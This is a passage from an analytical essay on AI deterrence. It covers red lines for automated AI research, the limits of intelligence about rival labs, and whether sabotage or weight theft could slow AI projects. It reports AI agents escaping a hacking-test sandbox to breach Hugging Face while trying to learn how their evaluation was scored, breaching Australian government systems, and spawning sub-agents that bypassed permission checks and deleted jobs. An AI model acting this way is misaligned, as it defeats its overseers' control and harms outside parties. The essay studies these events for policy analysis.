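The "salami slicing" problem affects the recursion line more than any other, because AI systems take over research gradually. A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's essay partly answers this by arguing that the danger to a state comes from the gap between its AI and its rival's, not from the rival's AI alone. On this view, small steps matter little while both sides take them. But the red line would then depend on the threatening state's own progress, and the rival might not know where it was.

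A deterrence regime can set a threshold for a response even if AI progress is gradual. Speed limits are arbitrary points on a continuous scale, but drivers understand them, and they work because drivers and police measure speed in the same units. However, there is no agreed way to measure how automated an AI laboratory is.

Abecassis also objects that developers can produce a dangerous skill without aiming for it. A company that trains a better programming assistant also makes it better at AI research, which consists largely of programming. A government may therefore be unable to ask its rival to stop only the dangerous project, because the useful project may be the same one.

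Capabilities also grow after training, because developers can train a finished model further or give it "scaffolding", software that lets it use tools, plan and check its work. A model that passes an inspection in March could be dangerous by June without another large training run. Abecassis adds that developers themselves have failed to predict how good their next model would be at finding software flaws. OpenAI's experience with Astra fits this, because the company was already running experiments with the model when it saw the evidence and tightened security.

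These objections are strong against red lines based on what a model can do, but much weaker against limits on chips, because a chip is the same object whatever software it runs.

### Threatening to get inspections

Abecassis argues that a state can't use the threat of sabotage to win inspections if it needs those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. He considers threatening property unrelated to AI instead, but says this seems unprecedented and expects governments to resist it as blackmail. He also thinks states would have to scrutinize anything they learned this way extremely closely.

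Hendrycks and Khoja would start with espionage and loosely defined lines, then use inspections to support more precise ones. If a recursion proved too close to superintelligence to serve as the trigger, the same inspections could help states enforce an earlier line. This sequence works only if espionage is good enough to make the first threats believable.

A state could also make refusing inspections the trigger. It could name one large data center and threaten to cut its power unless inspectors were inside by a certain date. The state would not need to know what was happening in the building, because everyone would see whether the inspectors got in. But this is compellence, which is harder than deterrence, and it treats a company protecting its trade secrets as severely as one running a recursion. It would also do nothing about sites the state had not found. Abecassis's objection therefore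 leaves open the possibility that threats could win inspections, but it shows that the first threats would be crude and might fall on harmless projects.

### Whether a vague line can deter

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need precise red lines. They point out that the United States protects its power grid with a vague nuclear threat and that courts enforce deliberately loose terms such as "reasonable". But they accept that a threat can be too vague, since a rival would learn almost nothing from a threat to sabotage "AGI".

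The grid example is convincing for grids but carries over poorly to AI research, where a threat would leave both the prohibited act and the response unclear. A state knows when it is attacking a power station, and in peacetime it has little reason to come close to doing so. AI companies, however, approach the recursion line through ordinary work, and each step toward it makes them more competitive. A vague threat might lead a cautious government to stop early, but an ambitious one could always decide that it had not reached the line yet. Abecassis's Taiwan example differs from AI research in the same way. The United States is vague about how it would respond to a large-scale Chinese attack, but such an attack would be hard to mistake for anything else.

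The legal example applies less well to deterrence between states. A driver accused of failing to take reasonable care can look to a long record of earlier cases, and both sides have to accept the court's decision. If the court is wrong, somebody may lose money, but they can appeal. The United States and China have no such court and no earlier cases, and a missile strike can't be undone. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that continuous talks would clarify how each state would respond to specific developments, which might gradually serve the same purpose as case law. If talks fail, they say, an early act of sabotage can show the rival that it has gone too far. But the sabotage would already have done damage, and the rival may draw the wrong conclusion from it.

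Their argument about the weakness of precise rules is stronger. They describe tax law as fragile because it avoids loose standards. This is exaggerated, since American companies can deduct "reasonable" salaries, but people do arrange their affairs to fall just inside an exact limit. A state facing a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations could do several runs of 9 × 10²³. The best arrangement may be an exact limit that triggers questions and inspections, combined with a vaguer threat against anyone who stays under the limit but defeats its purpose.

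### The recursion line in late 2026

Recent measurements of automated AI research show how hard the recursion line would be to apply. In its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. If the figure kept rising by 23 points every seven months, it would reach 100 percent in early 2028, about when OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. If it instead doubled again in seven months, it would reach 92 percent by May 2027.

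Neither date would necessarily mark a recursion. Ten three-hour tasks make up most of a working week. An agent with a 46 percent chance of completing each task would complete all ten about 0.04 percent of the time. If it could recognize its failures and make up to three independent attempts at each task, its chance would be about 18 percent. Agents with the same 46 percent success rate could therefore do very different amounts of independent research.

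The average also obscures large differences between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Other measures of OpenAI's research give different results. According to OpenAI, by mid-August its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, or about three-quarters of all working time. But people had intervened in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range, and high-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output. A rival government would also have to trust OpenAI's decisions to judge success with its own AI-based classifier and to leave out cases where the outcome was uncertain.

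Anthropic has set itself something closer to a red line. Its safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, thinks it already has.

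She bases this on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to which she did not contribute. Her colleagues spent about eleven weeks on company data and interviews, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If a foreign government had set a doubling as its threshold for attack, whether Anthropic had crossed it would depend on which analysis the government used.

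Cotra argues that doubling the pace of AI progress requires a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods, so if AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labor, so labor has to become four to nine times as productive. She raises this to about ten because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain. Kwa (2026), also at METR, starts from an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic merges each day and concludes only that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagree even with that.

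Whether a company has crossed a line can also depend on wording. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version said the company had plausibly exceeded that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's July models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

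Neither company's figures show a recursion as Hendrycks defines it, because people still take part in the research. OpenAI's researchers set priorities and decide which results to pursue. No score on two-to-four-hour tasks could establish whether a recursion was under way, since agents might complete every task they received while people still chose the tasks. But a state that waits for full automation may wait too long. METR (2026) pointed out in a review of an earlier Anthropic report that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

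A state could instead draw the line at an event, such as a company letting its AI systems choose and start the next large training run without a person's approval. Unlike a percentage, this is a yes-or-no test. But the company could employ someone to approve whatever the systems proposed, which would look much like real supervision to outsiders.

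## What a rival can observe, and how it can be wrong

A government that draws any red line has to find out whether a rival has crossed it. It can fairly easily observe the buildings, power supply and chips behind a frontier AI project, but an intelligence recursion consists of the developers' methods, the purpose of each run and the results, which are much harder to observe.

### Buildings, power and chips

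Satellite photographs reveal a large data center long before it opens, because builders have to clear the land, put up the halls and bring in power lines. Analysts can estimate how much electricity the site will use from the size and number of its cooling fans, since nearly all the power ends up as heat. Epoch AI, a research group, makes such estimates from commercial images. Infrared images can show whether the site is running yet.

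Power use gives a rough upper limit on computation. An H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, so a site with 100 megawatts could run about 70,000 of them. At 40 percent of their rated speed, those chips would take about ten hours to pass 10²⁴ operations, the point at which MIRI's draft agreement bans a training run. But the same site might instead spend the whole year answering customers' questions.

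Changes in power use give some clue to what the chips are doing. During a training run, thousands of chips pause together to exchange results, so power demand can jump up and down within seconds, whereas demand from a chatbot service rises and falls with its users' daily activity. An outsider would need a meter near the site or access to the grid operator's computers to see this, and companies smooth out the jumps because sudden changes can damage equipment. A recursion would be even harder to recognize, because much of it would consist of finished AI systems working as researchers, which might look from outside like a busy chatbot service.

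A rival can use factory output, customs records and company accounts to estimate how many advanced chips a country receives, apart from smuggled ones. These sources do not show who uses the chips, and a count of chips inside China would miss any that Chinese developers rent abroad.

Governments are no longer the only ones that can make such observations. The OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Expose U.S. Military Movements During Iran Conflict* (2026) describes private companies that used AI to analyze satellite and other open data and revealed sensitive American military activity. One of them, Jing'an, claimed to have locked onto more than 100 US warships and dozens of military aircraft within days, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). American officials doubted that such firms could penetrate the communications of stealth aircraft. A data center should be easier to track than a warship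 because it doesn't move, but conversations inside it are as hard to intercept as a pilot's radio messages.

### Methods, purposes and results

Some of this information is public. OpenAI has published how many research tasks its agents complete, and METR has estimated how much AI speeds up Anthropic's work, so a Chinese analyst can partly track American progress toward recursion without spying. Many Chinese developers release their model weights, which lets American analysts test them directly. But a company usually finishes a model some time before releasing it, and may keep a better one for its own use.

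A government needs spies or intercepted messages to learn the rest. An engineer may know what a training run is for and whether it worked, but perhaps only for one team. A paid informant also has a reason to exaggerate. Intercepted messages show what employees tell one another when they think nobody else is reading, but they also contain boasts, jokes and plans that are never carried out.

Two incidents in October 2026 suggest that leading American companies are still vulnerable to both methods. In one, eSecurity Planet reported, a security startup called Cathedral used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Cathedral said the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations, and said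 Cathedral had overstated the risk. If Cathedral is right about the messages, the intrusion matters more for observation than Anthropic's reply suggests, because a government may learn more about a project's progress from its staff's messages than from model weights. Salary records could also help it decide whom to recruit.

In the other incident, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. The case may have nothing to do with a foreign government, but a recording of executives discussing their plans could reveal a project's purpose, which satellite photographs cannot.

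Each incident involved a single point of access, which the company can close once it discovers the breach. A deterrence regime needs more than occasional observation, because a rival might start a recursion the week after a spy lost access.

### Arnold's argument and the DeepSeek surprise

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks observation is MAIM's critical weakness. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that a state could raise a false alarm or miss a real threat. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing toward superintelligence, when it was preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model design, and Washington would fail to act when it should have.

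Arnold gives four reasons to expect such mistakes. The best supported is that compute, chips and data centers may be a poor guide to progress, because better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data can matter as much. His example is DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, which needed much less money and infrastructure than the leading American models. He quotes a report in The Cipher Brief that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise.

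Satellite photographs would probably not have helped American officials. DeepSeek reported training the base model for R1 on 2,048 Nvidia chips, which would need about 3 megawatts, too little to stand out from ordinary data centers. But DeepSeek had offered the public a preview of R1 in November 2024 and published a technical report on the base model that December. The surprise supports Arnold's claim that counting buildings is not enough, but it is weaker evidence that a rival's progress is unobservable, because officials could have learned a lot by reading what DeepSeek published and trying its models.

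His second reason is that breakout times may be short. Progress may come in spurts, and spies may be too slow to report a breakthrough before the rival uses it.

Third, the work is spread out. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs developing frontier models, some with several sites, and more in Europe. An intelligence service could narrow the list to the few sites with enough chips for a recursion, but it would then risk missing a lab like DeepSeek. He expects the United States to have the harder job, despite the openness of Chinese models, because Chinese companies have close ties to their government and China puts few limits on its own counterintelligence. China might then see American projects fairly well while the United States had to guess about Chinese ones, so mutual deterrence would rest on very unequal knowledge.

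Finally, spying can itself increase tension. A spy who can report a rival's progress can often steal its methods too, so the rival can't tell whether the spy's government wants to preserve the balance or get ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that inspections will eventually separate dangerous projects from ordinary ones, but Arnold doubts that either government would tell them apart both accurately and in time.

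### How often an alarm would be true

Even good intelligence produces mostly false alarms if its target is rare. Suppose a government watches 1,000 suspected projects, of which 5 percent have crossed its red line. It detects 80 percent of those that have, and raises false alarms about 10 percent of the rest.

Fifty projects have crossed the line, and the government detects 40 of them. The other 950 have not, but 95 of them also set off alarms. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, about 30 percent, are true. If the government attacked after every alarm, it would hit 95 projects that had not crossed the line and miss ten that had.

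There are far fewer than 1,000 frontier AI projects, but the same reasoning applies to a single project that a government thinks has a 5 percent chance of having crossed the line. The reasoning uses Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability given new evidence. If *p* is the probability before the alarm, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the probability after the alarm is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The table changes one number at a time.

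| Change to the example | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| No change | 30% |
| 1% of projects have crossed the line | 7% |
| 20% have crossed the line | 67% |
| Detection rate falls to 50% | 21% |
| Detection rate rises to 95% | 33% |
| False-alarm rate rises to 20% | 17% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 1% | 81% |

Catching more of the projects that have crossed the line hardly makes alarms more reliable, because most alarms come from the much larger number of projects that have not. Reducing false alarms makes them much more reliable, but a government usually does this by demanding stronger evidence, and then it misses more of the real cases.

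A second source can also help. If two independent methods with the same error rates both raise the alarm, the probability that the alarm is correct is 77 percent, up from 30 percent with one method, although both would raise it in only 64 percent of real cases. If both sources are repeating the same informant, the second provides no further evidence.

The starting probability is the hardest number to justify because it largely reflects how suspicious the government already was. If one official starts at 20 percent and another at 5 percent, the first will think an alarm is probably true and the second will think it is probably false, even though both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence.

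If an attack would certainly work, a 30 percent chance that the alarm is true justifies attacking only if ignoring a true alarm would be more than 2.4 times as bad as attacking by mistake. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's fear of extinction may therefore attack even though they know the alarm is probably false.

### Mistakes that governments have made

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defense command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a simulation had got into the live warning system. The United States launched fighters, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly, found that they had detected no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes.

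The Soviet Union had a similar scare on September 26, 1983, when its new early-warning satellites signaled five incoming American missiles. The sensors had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm because he distrusted the new system and thought a real American attack would involve far more than five.

Both alarms ended well partly because the Americans could check theirs against other sensors, and Petrov could compare his with a clear idea of what a real attack would look like. A government worried about a recursion has never seen one and may have no second source. However, it would probably have days or weeks to think, while Petrov had minutes.

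American intelligence agencies had more time to assess Iraq's weapons and were still wrong. In October 2002 they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After invading in March 2003, the United States found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about these weapons.

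Several separate errors seemed to support one another. The CIA thought Iraq wanted aluminum tubes for enriching uranium, but they were for ordinary rockets, as Energy Department experts had suspected. Much of the case for mobile biological weapons laboratories came from a single defector, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story. Analysts also noticed more suspicious trucks at Iraqi ammunition depots in 2002, without realizing that American satellites had begun photographing the depots more often. An agency that doubles its photographs of Chinese data centers could make the same mistake, because it will see more activity even if nothing has changed.

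The analysts' starting assumptions also mattered. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had found that Iraq's nuclear program was further along than the CIA had believed, so the agencies were determined not to underestimate it again. American officials embarrassed at having underestimated DeepSeek might overcorrect in the same way.

AI can now introduce errors into intelligence. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed for CNN in September that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, because of a false intelligence report. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked an AI chatbot about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons program. The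 analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). The familiar format apparently made it look like ordinary, checked work.

Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found out how the analyst had produced it. One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war". CNN relied on four unnamed sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. Neither the Pentagon nor the command commented.

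The analyst passed on the chatbot's wrong answer without checking it, and the military began an operation before anyone had traced the claim back to its source. Schuler adds that American military and intelligence organizations have no single standard for verifying information that comes from AI. Analysts watching AI projects will be tempted to use such tools because they have to sort through huge numbers of photographs, permits and messages. If two agencies ask similar chatbots about the same data, their reports may share a mistake but look like independent confirmation. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* raises the related worry that AI in and around nuclear command systems may give leaders false confidence in what they are told.

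Sometimes the right information exists but doesn't reach the people who need it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes an investigation into the American missile strike on an Iranian school in February 2026, which killed an estimated 120 children. It cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found the military had missed an analyst's note that the building was a school, and that its computer systems did not share information properly. A note about what a data center is for could be missed in the same way.

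### When AI agents attack on their own

A government can also be wrong about who attacked its own side, and why. In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on a company server, stole credentials, and used them to enter several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events and found that AI agents had carried out the whole attack. It reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which AI model the agents used.

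Hugging Face published this on July 16. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described an unnamed attacker. On July 21 OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own, according to *Who's watching the machines?* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine Beijing Review.

Nobody at OpenAI had ordered the attack. The company was testing its models' hacking abilities in an isolated environment, and the agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get out. OpenAI calls their actions unintended, a byproduct of trying to solve the tests. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 agents had joined in, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI did not know at first that it was responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company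 found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some of OpenAI's credentials. Hugging Face had already canceled them because the attacker had used them.

For some days, neither the victim nor the owner of the agents knew who was behind the attack. It looked a lot like the work of an intelligence service because it involved a previously unknown flaw, stolen credentials and decoy activity. Suppose similar agents had broken into a Chinese AI company during a crisis over Taiwan and ruined a training run. Chinese investigators might correctly trace the attack to an American company's computers but wrongly conclude that Washington had ordered it. American officials would deny it, but China would have little reason to believe them, since they would also deny an attack they had ordered.

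MAIM would make this mistake more likely. If both governments had announced that they were ready to sabotage each other's AI projects, investigators would start with a higher probability that any intrusion was sabotage. The same ambiguous evidence would then look more convincing, by the reasoning in the Bayes example. A government that really had attacked could also blame runaway agents. *Dark models* (Lee 2026) argues that AI is already making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish.

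OpenAI's agents have broken into government systems too. *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that on June 18, during an internal test, an agent researching public spending on medicines got into a portal run by Services Australia. The Australian government did not hear about it for almost three months. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the portal held private Medicare data, though the agents did not access anyone's medical records. In October OpenAI disclosed a break-in at another Australian agency. Australia is an American ally, and its prime minister called the June incident "obviously unacceptable" but did not treat it as an American attack. A rival government that discovered such an intrusion on its own, with no explanation from the company,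 would have less reason to be patient.

China's reaction to another incident is somewhat reassuring. In May and June, OpenAI agents took over a German programmers' wiki and posted more than 10,000 messages, including tips on cheating in tests and avoiding restrictions. Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of State Security discussed this as a failure of AI safety and did not describe it as an American operation. But the ministry was writing about a website in Germany, months later, when the cause was known. It might have been less calm about an unexplained attack on a Chinese laboratory.

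A quick explanation could prevent the worst misunderstandings. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that, before the September 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, American officials announced plans for an incident line on AI risk. The line will be of little use if the company responsible for an incident doesn't know what its agents have done, as happened at OpenAI in July, or waits months to tell anyone.

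## Whether cyber sabotage could stop an AI project

A government that correctly identifies a dangerous project still needs a way to stop it. Supporters of MAIM hope that insiders and hackers could do this without a missile strike. If covert methods cause only short delays, a state that wants more than that will have to threaten more severe action.

### Ways in

Security at the leading AI companies has been poor for years. In 2024 Gladstone AI, a firm that advises American agencies, met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers, and The Washington Times (2024) reported that the firm found "pitiful" protection against spies at some of them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's report, says that Anthropic does not design its protections to stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers with new attack methods, and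 that no other frontier developer could stop them either.

Junior insiders can also sabotage an AI project. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on tampering with AI models, points out that junior engineers handle the training data, code and weights, and attract less attention than executives. It also judges crude sabotage, such as making a model less capable or wasting its computing power, to be easier than giving a model secret loyalties. Crude sabotage is enough for a state that only wants to slow its rival down.

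An attacker can also go through suppliers. AI companies rely on open-source software, and Tucker (2026) reported in *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it* that hackers were already targeting it in August 2026. AI companies also rent much of their computing power. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online critique, argues that a company's model weights are no safer than the cloud providers that host them. Training runs hosted by those providers are also no safer than the providers themselves.

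Sabotage can be mistaken for accidental failures. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

### Why the damage may not last

David Abecassis of MIRI expects sabotage to slow a project but not stop it. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference long before the run finished and could go back to a saved copy. A single software attack on a large country's AI chips is also unlikely to reach most of them before somebody turns off the power, because the chips are of different types, in many places, and under different operators. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have hit.

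Meta's experience also supports Abecassis. Breakdowns interrupted its training every three hours, which gave the company a lot of practice at recovering, and its chips still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training.

An accident at Anthropic came close to testing the effects of sabotage. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources, and the agent started other agents that could skip the usual permission checks. One of them deleted many jobs, probably by mistake. No monitoring covered these agents, and the company found out only because the jobs were gone. A saboteur with the same access could have done the same damage on purpose, but the deletions would have revealed the intrusion.

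Saboteurs generally face a tradeoff between doing damage and staying hidden. A fault that wasted 5 percent of a project's computing power would delay it by about 18 days a year, even if nobody ever found it. A fault that wasted half would delay it by six months a year, but engineers would start looking for the cause almost at once.

Delaney suggests that China could get around this by hiding malicious code in an American model, or just claiming that it had, which might make the United States afraid to use the model for military work. Saved copies are little help to a developer who doesn't know which of them are clean. This seems to be the best argument that covert sabotage could do lasting harm, because the developer might have to retrain the model from scratch. But a false claim would probably work only once or twice, and a government desperate to win might use the model anyway.

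The record of cyberwarfare also gives reason for doubt. *Against racing to AGI* notes that even powerful states have struggled to severely damage chosen targets with cyberattacks, and that even wars have produced few high-impact cases.

### Tabletop exercises

Abecassis describes two tabletop exercises about advanced AI, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, in which people play governments and other actors in an imagined crisis. The players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both projects slowed down but continued. He had not come across a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he calls this "obviously a limited sample".

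These results show very little about what sabotage can do. Nobody attacks a real data center in a game, so the organizers have to decide how much harm each attack does. If they assume a cyberattack delays a project by two months, the project will lose two months in the game. Repeating the game doesn't test that assumption if every run uses it.

The exercises are slightly better evidence of how people behave. Players whose projects came under attack kept going, contrary to what MAIM's supporters hope. But players risk nothing, and a president in a real crisis might be more willing to negotiate.

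If sabotage slowed both sides equally, the country that was behind would gain less than it might expect. Suppose the United States is 12 months from superintelligence and China is 18 months away. Sabotage that halves the speed of both projects changes these figures to 24 and 36 months. Everyone has more time for safety research and diplomacy, but the United States still gets there first, and its lead grows from six months to a year. To catch up, China would have to do more damage than it suffered.

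### Stealing the weights

A country that is behind can also catch up without destroying anything, by stealing its rival's model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five levels of protection according to the attackers each should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
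| 3 | Criminal syndicates and most insiders |
| 4 | Leading states' routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations |

The Financial Times reported on December 4, 2026, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said this was well below what they need against China. Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair objection to the exact rating, but Anthropic conceded the main point in its own August report. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts the leading companies at roughly level 3.

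Level 3 is close to what MAIM requires, which is security that stops thieves but not rival governments, as Barnett and Scher also describe it. The companies seem to have reached level 3 by accident, and they don't intend to stay there. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's 2026 safety policy recommends level 4 for the industry. Delaney lists not pursuing level 5 among the policies that would suit people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence. But it would be hard to persuade a company or its shareholders to leave its most valuable property exposed to Chinese spies for the sake of stability.

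A thief may not need a model's weights. A later RAND report extends the five levels to "algorithmic insights", the methods that make a model good, and finds these insights harder to protect because they are spread across an organization. Chinese companies have also copied American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this through millions of requests, and say it significantly shortened the companies' development time. Anthropic expects stealing weights to become more attractive as companies block distillation.

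Sabotaging an AI project makes it harder to steal from. A ruined training run leaves the spy with no model to steal, and the investigation may expose the spy. A state that is keeping up by stealing therefore has a good reason not to use the same access for sabotage, at least until it thinks its rival is about to pull ahead.

### AI that finds software flaws

In 2026 AI became very good at finding the software flaws that hackers exploit. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reported that Anthropic's model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The improvements that made the model better at fixing flaws also made it better at exploiting them. Anthropic kept it from the public and started a program to secure critical software first. Some researchers told Fortune (2026) that smaller,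 cheaper and openly available models might already be able to do much of the same work, which would give defenders less of a head start than Anthropic intended.

AI has helped attackers. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a state-sponsored group had manipulated its coding agent into spying on about thirty organizations. Anthropic (2026) reviewed later cases of misuse and concluded that AI lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* summarized the finding as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". But these are only the cases Anthropic caught, and nearly all involved its weaker models. They would not include a government carefully using its own tools.

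A July test by the UK AI Security Institute gives some idea of what stronger models might do. The institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with internet access and without the normal safeguards. In ten runs, AI agents acted against real targets outside the exercise. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, though it had picked the wrong project. AI companies depend on software of this kind.

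Defenders can use the same models, but they have to be thorough. If a company's systems contain 100 serious flaws and it fixes 95 of them, an attacker with a 20 percent chance of finding each of the other five has a 67 percent chance of finding at least one. If the company fixes 99, the attacker's chance falls to 20 percent. The company also has to install the fixes everywhere, including on its suppliers' systems, and software updates can't prevent an engineer from taking a bribe. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) reported that more than 100 signatories, including leaders of AI companies, warned in August 2026 of a "limited window" to prepare.

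AI probably helps attackers more at first, while old software is still full of unfixed flaws. Later it may help defenders more, and frontier AI companies should be among the first to benefit because they have the best models. A country behind in AI would then be searching for flaws with a weaker model than its target had already used to find and fix them. That would weaken MAIM, because the country that is behind has the most reason to attack.

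### The secrecy dilemma

A threat deters only if the other side knows about it. The Soviet Union could parade its missiles through Moscow without making them less dangerous. But a state that reveals how it could get into a rival's AI company gives the company what it needs to keep the state out. If the state says nothing, its access stays useful but doesn't affect the rival's decisions.

A government can partly avoid this problem by saying that it can disrupt AI projects without revealing its methods, though a rival may think it is bluffing. It can also demonstrate its ability with a small attack, but it then loses one way into the rival's systems. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States combine a detailed, largely classified plan with a deliberately less specific public position. However, this recommendation is meant to deter attacks on American AI, and the paper's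 examples of responses are economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences. A software update can't remove the threat of sanctions, so this approach works better for threatening to punish sabotage than for threatening to commit it.

AI companies' public statements also make it more believable that China could break into their systems. When Anthropic says that it can't stop the best state hackers, Washington learns, without Beijing revealing anything, that American AI projects are vulnerable. Such statements do not show that China could do lasting damage once inside, which is what Abecassis doubts.

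Attackers also lose secret access over time as companies replace software, close accounts and move staff without knowing that they are shutting out a spy. If an attacker has a 10 percent chance each month of losing a particular way in, it has only a 28 percent chance of still having it after a year. A government that wants a standing threat therefore has to keep finding new ways in, and can't be sure they will work on the day it needs them.

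### How long a delay sabotage could buy

One successful attack on a training run would probably delay a project by a few weeks, or a few months if the developers had to start again. A long campaign could delay it further. If an attacker ruined three weeks' work four times a year, the project would have 40 productive weeks out of 52, and two years of work would take about two years and seven months. That seven-month delay could cancel a six-month American lead only if American sabotage did nothing to slow China in return, and it could not cancel a one-year lead.

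The value of a delay also depends on when it happens. Losing three weeks would hurt a project far more during an intelligence recursion than before it. But if the recursion took only two months, an attacker would have time for at most one or two attempts.

Delaney gives one of the few published estimates. He sees a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose its place as a great power and, if it did, a 60 percent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, which makes 42 percent overall. After allowing for the possibility that the United States would refuse to back down, he puts the chance of MAIM slowing AI by six months or more at about 25 percent. But the attacks he considers include hacking, assassinations, missiles and nuclear weapons, so the chance of such a delay from covert methods alone must be lower.

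It seems reasonable to guess that a two-year campaign of nonviolent cyber and insider sabotage would delay an AI project by three to nine months. No government has published the results of such a campaign, if one has ever taken place, so the estimate can't be checked against a real case. The delay might be close to zero for a well-defended project, or more than a year if the developers stopped trusting their own models.

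## Attacking, hiding and hardening data centers

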